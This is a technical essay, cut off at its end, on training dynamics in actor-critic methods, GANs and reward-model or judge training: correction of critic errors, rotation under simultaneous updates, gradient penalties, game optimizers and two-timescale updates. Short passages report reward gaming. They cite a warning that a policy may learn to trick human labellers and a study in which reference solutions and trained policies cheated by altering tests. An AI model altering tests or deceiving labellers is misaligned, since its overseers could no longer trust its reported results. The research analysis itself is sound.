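In actor-critic methods, the critic gains nothing when the actor does badly. If rewards contain no noise, an accurate critic has a loss of 0 whether the actor's return is high or low, so both models can reach their best possible result together. The two models in a GAN can't, because the discriminator's loss is the GAN objective V with its sign reversed. Even an optimal discriminator has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, when the generator succeeds, and its loss can approach 0 only if the generator's samples are easy to tell from real ones.

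The second part of the reply is that the actor's tendency to choose overrated actions helps to correct the critic's estimates of them. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this "corrective feedback" in *DisCor*. The table follows an actor with three actions in a one-step task, and a critic that learns an action's true reward as soon as the actor tries it.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
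| True reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| First estimate | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| After the actor tries C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After the actor tries B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

After two attempts, both overestimates are gone. But A is still underestimated, and because B now has the highest estimate, an actor that always follows the critic never tries A. The critic's estimates are exact for every action the actor takes, so those actions leave no error to reduce. Corrective feedback keeps the actor from exploiting the critic's errors, but finding the best action still requires exploration.

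### When correction fails

Correction needs new data, which some settings don't provide. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy and critic learn from a fixed dataset and can't test new actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the difficulty as answering counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the policy had acted differently. According to *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), training never directly minimizes errors on actions outside the data, and those errors build up through the critic's targets. For such actions, the critic is close to a fixed evaluator because its errors aren't directly corrected, even though its parameters are still changing.

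*RAMBO-RL* (2022) includes a small example in which the dataset covers only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. A policy trained on a learned model of this environment chose an action near 1, where the model's errors led to overestimated values. Once the model was trained to be pessimistic outside the data, the policy chose an action of about 0.3, the best that the data supported.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the same effect across 20 tasks. It compares several ways of using a critic trained on fixed data to improve actions from a generative policy. One method took the critic's gradient at points that didn't resemble the dataset's actions. It found actions with higher predicted values than any other method did, but the critic had overestimated these actions, which lay outside the data and performed poorly when the policy used them.

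New data can also arrive too slowly to correct the critic before the actor changes its behavior. Suppose each update removes 10% of the critic's error on the action the actor is taking. After five updates, 59% of the error remains, so an actor that switches to a new, equally overrated action every five updates always acts on a badly wrong estimate. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced the algorithm TD3, proposes delaying each policy update until the value estimate has converged. In practice, according to Spinning Up, TD3 updates the policy less often than the critic.

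The last failure can happen even when data is plentiful and arrives quickly, because the critic's target may be wrong. If the critic overestimates the value of the next state by 2 and γ is 0.9, the target for the current action is too high by 1.8. Repeating the action reproduces the same wrong target. Only a better estimate of the next state's value can fix it, and the policy may rarely visit that state.

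Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states: a root, two states below it, and four leaves that hold the rewards. A policy that chooses at random visits the root in every episode but any given leaf in only a quarter of them. Most updates are therefore to the upper states, whose targets depend on poorly learned values at the leaves. The states also share parameters in the critic, so an update based on a wrong target can spoil another state's correct value. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a family of larger trees, the number of training rounds needed can grow exponentially with depth, even if the critic can represent the right values almost perfectly.

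They also measured whether visiting a state reduced the critic's error there. Their tasks had few states, and they gave the critic every possible transition, so missing data couldn't explain the result. When the targets were true values, errors shrank at frequently visited states until learning converged around iteration 25, but when the targets came from the critic's own estimates, errors tended to grow for long periods at the states the policy visited most.

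Their remedy, DisCor, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. Its final success rate on a set of robotic manipulation tasks was 50% higher than that of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. The gain supports their diagnosis because DisCor changes which data the critic emphasizes and leaves the actor's objective unchanged.

### Retrained reward models and judges trained on reference answers

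When developers retrain a reward model on human comparisons of the policy's latest responses, it learns alongside the policy, as a discriminator does. But it is closer to a critic, because people choose the response they prefer, so a better response can get a better label. The new comparisons also help correct the reward model's errors, because labellers see the responses that the old version overrated.

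The FAR.AI essay agrees that human feedback of this kind helps, but it warns that the policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. The reward model stays fixed between retraining rounds. The essay also warns that the policy may learn to trick the labellers. The reward model could then predict their labels perfectly and still reward bad responses, because the labels themselves would be wrong. More labels of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

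A small change in labelling would turn this reward model into a discriminator. If developers always marked a human-written reference answer as better than the policy's response, the label would again record who wrote the answer, and the policy's responses would be marked worse even if they improved.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a judge in this way for a language model that fixes bugs in Python programs. Given a problem, a buggy program and a proposed fix, the judge learned to predict whether a person or the model had written the fix. The optimal judge is given by the D* formula, applied separately to each prompt. The judge's labels don't record whether a fix works, even if the human fixes are called "reference answers".

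When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the language model learned to make small edits, as people do, but it didn't fix more programs correctly. Damani and colleagues suggest that this is because the size of an edit is easy to see in the human examples, while correctness is only implicit. In theory, if every human fix worked, an optimal discriminator would reject any failing fix, because none would appear in those examples. The trained discriminator was evidently far from optimal, so the result reflects what is easy for a discriminator to learn as much as what its training objective rewards.

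### What each evaluator cannot teach

In the same study, a language model trained with unit tests as the only reward fixed more bugs but often rewrote the whole program, even though the prompt told it not to. The reward didn't include that goal. This training method had no critic, but a perfect one wouldn't have helped. A one-line correction and a complete rewrite that pass the same tests have the same return, so an accurate critic must give them the same value. A critic can help the actor reach a goal sooner or more reliably, but only if the reward already includes that goal.

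A discriminator can add such a goal through its examples, but it can't reward a model for surpassing them. If an answer is better than anything the reference could contain, p_data and D* are both 0 at that point, just as they are for a meaningless answer. The FAR.AI essay similarly notes that imitation learning reaches its limit at around human performance. Restricting what the discriminator sees can partly avoid this problem. In a story-writing task, Damani and colleagues gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text. The discriminator then doesn't penalize improvements that don't show up in the descriptions, but some other reward has to encourage them.

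A discriminator also treats the reference's faults as part of the target. In another task from the same study, 10% of the example solutions cheated by altering the tests. If a policy cheats 90% of the time, the optimal discriminator scores a cheating solution at 0.10, which pushes the policy strongly towards honest solutions. If the policy cheats only 1% of the time, a cheating solution scores 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, which would push the policy back towards the examples' 10%. But the trained policy ended at about 1%, so its discriminator probably differed from the optimal one on these rare cases.

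A frozen judge can score a new response higher than anything in its training data, because a ranking learned from preferences has no built-in maximum. It can therefore reward a policy for improving on the examples, which an optimal discriminator can't do. But these scores are extrapolations, and without further training the judge can't correct the ones that are wrong.

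## Why simultaneous gradient updates rotate, and what damps them

At any setting of θ and ψ, each model's gradient gives the direction of its next update. The gradient vector field joins the two directions into a single arrow:

v(θ, ψ) = (−∇θ L_G, −∇ψ L_D)

Here L_G and L_D are the losses that the generator and the discriminator minimize. For an actor and a critic, w replaces ψ. A simultaneous update computes both gradients at the current parameters, then moves both models' parameters along v by an amount proportional to the step size h. The parameters stop changing only where v is zero.

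### The game Jacobian

Whether training reaches such a point depends on how the arrows change around it, which is what the game Jacobian describes. With one parameter per model, it has four entries:

| | Change in θ | Change in ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the generator's update | −∂²L_G/∂θ² | −∂²L_G/∂θ∂ψ |
| Effect on the discriminator's update | −∂²L_D/∂ψ∂θ | −∂²L_D/∂ψ² |

If both models minimized the same loss, the top-right and bottom-left entries would be equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Such a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. In a game, those two entries come from different losses. In a zero-sum game they have opposite signs, so the eigenvalues can be complex.

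If the generator controls θ, the discriminator controls ψ, and both lower the product θψ, their updates are −ψ and −θ, and the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The parameters approach zero along one direction and move away from it along another. If the discriminator raises the product instead, its update becomes θ, the eigenvalues become i and −i, and the parameters rotate around zero.

A pair of eigenvalues −a ± bi means the parameters circle the equilibrium at b radians per unit of training time (1/h updates), while their distance from it changes in proportion to e^(−at), so a is the damping. A policy trained against a frozen judge has only one loss, so b is zero and plain gradient updates can't make its parameters circle.

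Rotation also limits the step size. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) shows that simultaneous updates converge only if the step size h is below 2a/(a² + b²), where a is the damping rate and b is the rotation rate. With a = 1 and no rotation, the limit is 2. With a = 1 and b = 10, it is about 0.02. So a GAN can be stable in principle but need steps too small to be practical.

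### The Dirac-GAN

In 2018, Mescheder and colleagues introduced the Dirac-GAN, in which the generator and discriminator have one parameter each. Every real sample is 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator's raw score is D(x) = ψx. The objective is f(ψθ) + f(0), where the choice of f sets the loss. The original GAN uses f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which compares average raw scores instead of classifying samples, uses f(t) = t and limits the discriminator's slope.

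With f(t) = t and no limit on ψ, the objective is simply ψθ. The generator lowers it and the discriminator raises it, so a high score here marks a sample as generated, the reverse of the convention used so far. If primes denote rates of change during training, then

θ′ = −ψ and ψ′ = θ

Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator raises ψ, which gives positive numbers a higher score, and the generator responds by lowering θ. When θ reaches 0, the generator's output matches the data exactly, but ψ has risen to 1, its highest value. This slope keeps pushing θ down into negative values, where the same process runs in reverse. Nothing returns ψ to 0 when θ = 0, because a sample at 0 scores 0 for every ψ. The eigenvalues are ±i, so the parameters rotate without damping, and θ² + ψ² stays constant.

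With steps of finite size, the parameters also drift outwards. After one simultaneous update, the squared distance from the equilibrium is

(θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

so each update multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 updates and ends 37% further out, and after 1,000 updates the distance is 145 times its starting value. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With h = 0.01, covering the same training time takes 10,000 updates, and the distance grows by a factor of 1.65.

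Updating the models in turn, so that the discriminator's update uses the generator's new θ, stops the distance from the equilibrium from growing steadily. For step sizes below 2, the parameters then stay on a closed curve around the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues saw these stable cycles in simulation, with no sign of convergence.

Other losses have the same problem. In general, the eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i, which is ±0.5i for the original GAN. The non-saturating loss has the same eigenvalues, but it does converge with infinitely small steps. Its distance from the equilibrium shrinks at a rate of about 1/√t, so reducing that distance tenfold takes a hundred times as long.

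A faster discriminator doesn't help here either. If it learns k times faster, its update becomes ψ′ = kθ and the eigenvalues become ±i√k. With k = 100, the parameters circle ten times faster, still without damping. Theorems that guarantee convergence for a faster discriminator assume that its best response varies continuously with θ, but in this game ψ has no best value unless θ is 0. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues prove in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) that, for games of this type, long-run behaviour depends only on the product of the two learning rates, so it stays the same if one rate is doubled and the other halved.

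### The same calculation for a critic

A similar one-parameter game shows how a critic differs from a discriminator. The calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Let the reward for action a be −a², so the best action is 0, the same point as the real data in the Dirac-GAN. The actor's current action is θ, and the actor randomly tries actions slightly above and below θ. The critic uses least squares to fit a line with slope w to the resulting rewards.

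The true slope of the reward at θ is −2θ, so the regression moves w towards that value, while the actor follows w:

θ′ = w and w′ = −κ(w + 2θ)

Here κ is the critic's speed relative to the actor's, and the eigenvalues satisfy λ² + κλ + 2κ = 0. Below κ = 8 they are complex with real part −κ/2, so the parameters spiral inwards. Above κ = 8 they are real, and the parameters approach the equilibrium without circling. As κ grows, the eigenvalue closer to zero tends to −2, which is the rate for an actor that follows the true slope.

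| Critic's speed κ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.44i | Many circles, slowly shrinking |
| 1 | −0.5 ± 1.32i | Spirals inwards quickly |
| 8 | −4 (twice) | No circling |
| 100 | −2.04 and −97.96 | No circling |

The damping comes from the term −κw. When w is too large to fit the rewards, minimizing the squared error reduces it. The discriminator's update in the Dirac-GAN is θ regardless of ψ, so it has no such correction.

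The critic's damping depends on exploration, because κ is also proportional to the variance of the actions tried. If the actor stops varying its actions, the critic gets no information about the slope and the damping disappears. This helps explain the circling in the example from Zheng and colleagues described earlier, where the critic fits only the reward for the current action. There, the pull on w is proportional to θ² and fades as the actor nears the equilibrium.

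The calculation also assumes one-step tasks. In longer ones, the critic's reliance on its own predictions adds further terms to the Jacobian.

### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty gives the discriminator a damping term like the critic's. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's slope is ψ everywhere, so a penalty on the squared slope is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets its strength. The discriminator's update becomes

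ψ′ = θ − γψ

and the eigenvalues satisfy λ² + γλ + 1 = 0. For γ below 2, the parameters spiral inwards. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears and both eigenvalues are −1.

| Game | Equation for the eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dirac-GAN | λ² + 1 = 0 | Circles forever |
| Discriminator k times faster | λ² + k = 0 | Circles √k times faster |
| Gradient penalty γ | λ² + γλ + 1 = 0 | Converges; very slow if γ is large |
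| Critic with speed κ | λ² + κλ + 2κ = 0 | Converges; very slow if κ is small |

Replacing w with −ψ turns the critic's equations into those of a Dirac-GAN whose discriminator has a penalty of 1, learns κ times faster, and responds twice as strongly to θ. A critic's regression loss therefore already provides the damping that developers have to add to a GAN.

However, the critic's loss pulls w towards the correct slope, −2θ, while the penalty pulls ψ towards 0 regardless of where the generator is. A strong penalty therefore weakens the signal the generator needs. The slower eigenvalue is about −0.1 with γ = 10 and about −0.01 with γ = 100, so convergence at γ = 100 takes roughly 100 times as long as at γ = 2.

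The slope that the penalty targets also matters. WGAN-GP, a popular version of the Wasserstein GAN, penalizes slopes whose size differs from a fixed positive value, usually 1. Near the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN, this pushes ψ away from 0, where it should settle. Mescheder and colleagues prove that WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN if the learning rate and the number of discriminator updates per generator update are fixed.

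This result fits an earlier experiment in *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017), which trained a WGAN with a linear discriminator to learn the mean of a normal distribution. The parameters circled the solution, and adding the WGAN-GP penalty made the circles smaller but did not remove them.

For neural networks, Mescheder and colleagues propose two zero-centred penalties on the discriminator's gradient. R1 is (γ/2) times the average of ‖∇x D(x; ψ)‖² over real samples, and R2 is the same quantity averaged over generated samples. They prove that simultaneous and alternating updates with either penalty converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof requires that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, training starts close enough to the equilibrium, and the steps are small.

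In experiments, the penalties helped more on images than on two-dimensional data. On four two-dimensional datasets, with six network architectures, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than unregularized training or WGAN-GP. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on 1024 × 1024 pixel celebrity faces, unregularized training quickly led to mode collapse, while training with R1 remained stable.

### Damping that comes from the data

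Some GANs converge without a penalty. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017) proves that simultaneous updates with infinitely small steps converge exponentially fast near an equilibrium where the generator matches the data and the discriminator's raw score is 0 on every real sample. The result requires the loss to be curved at a score of 0, with f″(0) below 0, and both models to be expressive enough to react to small departures from equilibrium.

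The most restrictive assumption is that every generator close to the equilibrium has the same support as the real data, where a distribution's support is the set of samples it can produce. Nagarajan and Kolter relax this, but only by requiring that the discriminator also scores 0 on the slightly displaced samples of nearby generators.

The assumption matters because all the damping has to come from the discriminator's own entry in the Jacobian. The generator's own entry is 0 at the equilibrium, because a discriminator that scores everything 0 makes all generators equally good. The discriminator's entry is 2f″(0) times the average of (∂D/∂ψ)² over the real data. In the Dirac-GAN, ∂D/∂ψ equals x, and x is always 0 in the real data, so this average is 0.

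Now suppose that the real data have variance σ² around 0 and that the generator produces the same spread around θ. With the original GAN loss, the eigenvalues satisfy

λ² + (σ²/2)λ + 1/4 = 0

The damping is σ²/4 as long as the parameters still circle. It arises because a sloping discriminator misjudges real samples on one side of 0, so its loss now penalizes the slope. With σ = 0.1, the damping is only 0.0025, so the parameters circle about 32 times before their distance from the equilibrium falls by a factor of 2.7.

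Images probably resemble this case. Most arrangements of pixels don't look like a photograph, so real images may lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small change to the generator can move its outputs off that surface, where no real samples limit the discriminator's slope. Mescheder and colleagues note that the theorem may still apply when the data are tightly concentrated around such a surface, but the eigenvalues then lie very close to the imaginary axis.

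Developers can create the missing spread by adding random noise to both real and generated samples, a technique called instance noise. In the Dirac-GAN with the original loss, rotation disappears when the noise variance reaches 2. Noise doesn't help the linear loss f(t) = t, because f″(0) = 0. Nagarajan and Kolter show that a WGAN can circle indefinitely even when real and generated samples cover the same range.

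Mescheder and colleagues summarize which methods converge locally, comparing data that fill the whole space with data that may lie on a lower-dimensional surface:

| Method | Data fill the space | General case |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularized GAN | yes | no |
| WGAN | no | no |
| WGAN-GP | no | no |
| DRAGAN (penalty with a nonzero target slope) | yes | no |
| Instance noise | yes | yes |
| Consensus optimization | yes | yes |
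| Zero-centred penalty on real and generated samples | yes | yes |
| Zero-centred penalty on real samples (R1) | yes | yes |
| Zero-centred penalty on generated samples (R2) | yes | yes |

A "no" in the table means that convergence can fail, not that it always does. The results for WGAN and WGAN-GP assume a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that both might converge if the discriminator were kept exactly optimal, and that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice. The table also covers only training that starts near an equilibrium, so it can't be used to predict which method will find a good generator from a random start.

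### Optimizers designed for games

Other remedies change how gradients update both models, rather than adding a penalty on the discriminator's slope to its loss. In the formulas below, ω is the parameters of both models together, J is the game Jacobian, and Jᵀ is its transpose.

**Consensus optimization**, which Mescheder and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds the same cost to both losses, γ/2 times the squared length of v. The update direction becomes

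v − γJᵀv

The extra term pushes both models towards points where both gradients are small. In the Dirac-GAN, ‖v‖² is θ² + ψ², so this term pulls both parameters straight towards 0 and the eigenvalues become −γ ± i.

In an experiment with eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, the generator jumped between clusters under simultaneous updates but converged smoothly to all eight under consensus optimization. The measured eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis under simultaneous updates, and the term added by consensus optimization moved them to the left of it. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, both losses fluctuated strongly under ordinary alternating updates and stayed nearly constant under consensus optimization, though the images improved only slightly.

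Gradients vanish at maxima as well as minima, so a small gradient does not always mean that training has succeeded. For example, a single model minimizing −x²/2 should move away from 0, where the function has its maximum. Ordinary gradient descent does this, with x′ = x. Consensus optimization changes the update to x′ = x − γx, so for γ above 1 training converges to 0, the worst possible point. Mescheder and colleagues later acknowledged that the method can create false attractors like this one, especially in deep networks.

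**Symplectic gradient adjustment** avoids this problem by using only the part of the Jacobian that causes rotation. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) introduced the method. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, and the update direction is

v − λAᵀv

where λ is now the strength of the adjustment, not an eigenvalue. For a single loss, J is symmetric and A is zero, so the method reduces to ordinary gradient descent. In the Dirac-GAN, J is entirely antisymmetric, and the update is the same as in consensus optimization.

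The added term is always perpendicular to v, so it lengthens v and turns it in a direction that depends on the sign of λ. In the Dirac-GAN, an adjustment of strength 1 turns v by 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) gives a version of the algorithm that chooses the sign by testing whether the adjustment points towards or away from a nearby fixed point. Near a stable point, the chosen sign turns the update towards it.

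**The extragradient method** gets a similar effect without computing the Jacobian. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, credit it to a 1976 paper by Korpelevich. The algorithm takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, returns to the starting point, and takes the real step with the new gradients:

ω̃ = ω + h v(ω), then ω ← ω + h v(ω̃)

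In the Dirac-GAN, each arrow is tangent to a circle around the equilibrium, so following it leads slightly outwards. The arrow at the trial point has turned further, so it points slightly inwards when applied from the original position. The resulting update is exactly the consensus optimization update with γ = h. Each step requires a second gradient computation.

**Optimistic gradient updates** save this extra computation by reusing the previous gradient:

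ω_{t+1} = ω_t + 2h v_t − h v_{t−1}

The last two terms equal h[v_t + (v_t − v_{t−1})], which amounts to assuming that the arrow will change in the next step as it did in the last one. This works when the other model's behaviour is predictable from one step to the next. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, with this update, the parameters themselves converge in games such as the linear Dirac-GAN. The standard guarantee for ordinary gradient methods covers only the average of the parameters over time, and it applies only to convex-concave games, which exclude GANs with neural networks.

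They also tested the method on harder tasks. In a simulation with DNA sequences drawn from a known distribution, the optimistic generator consistently came closer to that distribution than generators trained with variants of gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, an optimistic version of the optimizer Adam achieved a better inception score than Adam. The inception score is high when a classifier recognizes each image confidently and the images cover many classes.

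**Negative momentum** reverses a standard optimization technique. Momentum adds a multiple β of the previous movement to each update:

ω_{t+1} = ω_t + h v_t + β(ω_t − ω_{t−1})

With a single loss, a positive momentum coefficient β speeds up progress in a consistent direction, but in a game it also carries the parameters further along the outward tangent. A negative β acts like friction. Gidel and colleagues prove that in linear games such as this one, alternating updates converge with momentum of −1/2 for one player and 0 for the other. Simultaneous updates diverged for every momentum value they analysed.

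This table applies the methods to the linear Dirac-GAN with h = 0.1. The factors, calculated from the update rules, describe the long-run change in distance from the equilibrium.

| Method | Factor per step | Factor over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 1.0050 | 145 |
| Alternating updates | 1.0000 | 1 |
| Alternating, with momentum of −1/2 for one player | 0.9989 | 0.33 |
| Extragradient | 0.9950 | 0.007 |
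| Optimistic gradient | 0.9949 | 0.006 |
| Consensus optimization or symplectic adjustment, strength 1 | 0.9055 | practically 0 |

These numbers are not a ranking of the methods for real GANs. The Dirac-GAN's training dynamics are purely rotational, so it favours strong corrections, and it has no maxima or other wrong points that training could converge to.

Evidence from images is also harder to interpret. Gidel and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, varying the discriminator's momentum. Negative values generally gave better samples. But they kept the generator's momentum at 0.5 and suggest that negative momentum helped by slowing the discriminator down, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of damping from that of a slower discriminator. They also used the saturating minimax loss, which practitioners usually avoid.

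### Rotation in real GANs

Until 2019, most of the evidence for rotation came from small examples. Berard and colleagues looked for it in GANs trained on a mixture of two normal distributions, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10. They used both the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP.

In one measurement, they drew a straight line from the initial parameters to the best ones found in training, and computed the cosine of the angle between this line and the gradient vector field at points along it. If the field only attracts, its arrows point along the line, and the cosine abruptly changes sign as the line passes the solution. If the field only rotates, the arrows are at right angles to the line almost everywhere, so the cosine is close to 0 except for a bump near the solution, which the line passes at a small distance.

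The bump appeared for every loss and dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it came with a change of sign, so the parameters were both circling and moving inward. The largest eigenvalues of the game Jacobian had large imaginary parts in all the models, which confirmed the circling. A control experiment with ordinary minimization showed no bump.

The eigenvalues of the non-saturating GAN clustered near the imaginary axis, while those of WGAN-GP spread further into the damped region. The Dirac-GAN would suggest the opposite, since WGAN-GP fails to converge on it. The Dirac-GAN correctly predicts that real GANs rotate, but it doesn't reliably predict which loss rotates least.

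Berard and colleagues also examined each model's loss separately. At a Nash equilibrium, neither model can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. The trained generators were instead at saddle points, where they could still have lowered their loss by moving in some directions while the discriminator stayed fixed. Yet most of these points were stable when both models trained together, and the samples were good.

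A small game shows how this is possible. Let the generator lower, and the discriminator raise, the quantity

−θ²/4 + θψ − ψ²/2

With ψ fixed at 0, the generator's loss is −θ²/4, so moving θ away from 0 in either direction lowers it. But when θ rises, the discriminator raises ψ, which increases the generator's loss at positive θ and pushes θ back toward 0. The eigenvalues are about −0.25 ± 0.66i, so the two models spiral into a point that the generator would leave if the discriminator were frozen.

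Stability didn't predict sample quality well either. Some models trained with Adam ended at points that were unstable according to the eigenvalues, but performed about as well as models that ended at stable points. On the mixture of normal distributions, the extragradient method reached a point with small gradients, while ordinary gradient descent kept fluctuating. Removing rotation mattered less for large image models than the theory might suggest, since an extragradient version of Adam had only slightly better inception scores than Adam on the image datasets.

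### Remedies in practice

GAN developers had started to reduce rotation before they had a theory of it. Gidel and colleagues found that the momentum values in well-known GAN papers fell over the years. WGAN and WGAN-GP used no momentum, even in networks that would normally need a high value. Gidel and colleagues suggest that this trend reflects the effect they analysed. Developers had also long preferred alternating updates, although most of the optimization theory dealt with simultaneous ones.

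Zero-centred gradient penalties are still in use. R3GAN, a more recent image GAN, uses both R1 and R2. These penalties are easy to adopt because they change only the discriminator's loss and work with any optimizer. Consensus optimization also needs only an added loss term, but that term involves the gradients of both models with respect to all their parameters, and it can draw training toward the wrong points. The extragradient method needs an extra gradient computation per step, which may not be worth the small gains that Berard and colleagues measured on images.

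The balance between these methods could be different for a language model trained against a judge that is also being trained. An R1 penalty can't steady the language model as it does an image generator, because the language model's updates don't use the gradient of the judge's score with respect to the text. Optimistic updates, the extragradient method and negative momentum need only an estimate of each model's gradient, which sampled outputs can provide, but noise may limit how well they work. In the experiments of Daskalakis and colleagues, optimistic updates stayed stable with sampled gradients only when the batches were reasonably large, and policy gradients for text are usually much noisier than the gradients in that small example.

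## Faster, slower and lagged evaluators

The optimizers above change the direction of each update, but developers more often change how quickly the two models learn relative to each other. They can make the evaluator learn faster, with a higher learning rate or several updates for each policy update, update the policy less often, or keep a second copy of the evaluator that lags behind the one in training.

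Suppose a critic and an actor would each get 1,000 updates. Either raising the critic's count to 2,000 or cutting the actor's to 500 gives a two-to-one ratio, but the first takes more computation and the second halves the actor's training. A lagged copy feeds scores from an older evaluator into part of the training, so changes spread more slowly while both update counts stay the same.

### The two-timescale argument

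Let θ change slowly and ψ change fast. While ψ trains, θ hardly moves, so ψ has time to settle at its best response to θ, written ψ*(θ). The slow model therefore trains as if it always faced that response:

θ′ = −∇θ L_G(θ, ψ*(θ))

The gradient here treats ψ as fixed at its current best response. In 1997 the mathematician Vivek Borkar proved a general version of this argument for noisy updates. It needs the following conditions:

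- Both models' average updates vary smoothly with the parameters, and the noise in them averages to zero.
- Both step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that training can still cover any distance. The slow model's step also becomes vanishingly small compared with the fast model's.
- For every fixed θ, training ψ alone leads to a single point ψ*(θ), which varies smoothly with θ.
- If ψ always stays at that point, θ converges.
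- The parameters stay bounded.

Step sizes of n^(−0.9) for θ and n^(−0.6) for ψ, where n is the number of updates, meet the condition. The step size for the fast model (ψ) is then about 8 times that for the slow model (θ) after 1,000 updates and about 63 times after a million. Practical systems usually keep this ratio roughly constant, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

The one-parameter critic from the previous section fits the argument because its best response to θ, w = −2θ, is unique and smooth. The actor then follows θ′ = −2θ, which matches the eigenvalue of about −2 found for a very fast critic.

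The Dirac-GAN has no such response, because ψ has no best value unless θ is 0, and then every ψ is equally good. Restricting ψ to values between −1 and 1 doesn't help, because the best response then jumps from −1 to 1 as θ passes 0. The generator then moves towards 0 at the same speed however close it is, so with a fixed step size it keeps jumping back and forth across 0.

A gradient penalty of strength γ gives the discriminator a unique, smooth best response, θ/γ. If the discriminator also learns k times faster, the eigenvalues satisfy

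λ² + kγλ + k = 0

With damping γ = 0.5 and equal speeds, the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.97i. When the discriminator is 16 times faster (k = 16), the rotation disappears, and at k = 100 the slower eigenvalue is −2.09, close to the limit of −1/γ = −2. A faster discriminator can therefore make weak damping more effective, but it can't add damping when γ = 0.

### Two time scales in GANs

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues apply this theory to GANs. Their rule gives the generator and discriminator separate learning rates, and they prove convergence for stochastic gradient updates and for the optimizer Adam. They also cite an earlier result for actor-critic methods, which guarantees convergence if the critic learns faster than the actor. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, explains that the discriminator converges when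 the generator is fixed, so it should still converge when the generator changes slowly enough.

The proof deals with gradients from small batches, whereas much of the earlier theory assumed averages over unlimited samples. But the proof also assumes that the discriminator has a stable, smoothly varying response, which the Dirac-GAN lacks. Neural networks don't automatically meet this assumption either, since many different weights can give the same output.

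Heusel and colleagues describe the end point as a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by making a small change on its own. Convergence doesn't guarantee this. The small game from the previous section, −θ²/4 + θψ − ψ²/2, converges to a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, even with a much faster discriminator. The discriminator's best response is ψ = θ, so the generator follows θ′ = −θ/2 and still converges to 0.

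*A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) reports that the rule outperformed conventional training in experiments on several image datasets, for both DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and WGAN-GP. These results support tuning the two rates separately, but they don't show that the discriminator reached its best response.

Developers can also take several discriminator steps per generator step. When the steps are small, this has nearly the same effect as raising the learning rate, but when they are large, the effects can be very different. In the penalized Dirac-GAN, suppose each discriminator step removes 10% of the gap between ψ and its best response. Five steps leave 59% of the gap, while one step five times as large leaves 50%. Twenty-five steps leave 7%, but one step 25 times as large overshoots and leaves a gap 1.5 times the original.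 Separate steps can also use fresh samples, which reduces the noise in the discriminator's training.

### Delayed policy updates

In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger delay the actor's updates because bad value estimates produce bad policies, which make the estimates worse. They describe the resulting method as a two-timescale algorithm, the kind that convergence proofs for linear critics often require.

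TD3 updates its actor once for every two critic updates. A longer delay between actor updates should reduce the error further, but TD3 trains its critics only once per environment step to keep the comparison with other algorithms fair, so waiting longer would have left too few actor updates and severely impaired learning.

They tested the delay by removing it from the full algorithm on four simulated robots. The table gives the return at the end of training, averaged over 10 runs of a million steps each.

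| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the delay |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,591 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 2,407 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 4,696 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 3,754 |

Without the delay, TD3's return fell by 27% on Hopper and by 10% on Ant, but rose slightly on the other two tasks. Only the Hopper result looks clear. In the main experiments, the standard deviation of TD3's best returns across runs was about 115 on Hopper and 1,000 on Ant, so the difference of 431 on Ant could easily be chance. Adding only the delay to a basic version of the algorithm raised the return on three tasks but lowered it on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 7,589.

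With the delay, TD3 reaches similar or better returns using half as many actor updates, which saves computation. However, the delay applies to both the actor and TD3's lagged copies, so removing it also makes the copies catch up twice as fast, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Target networks

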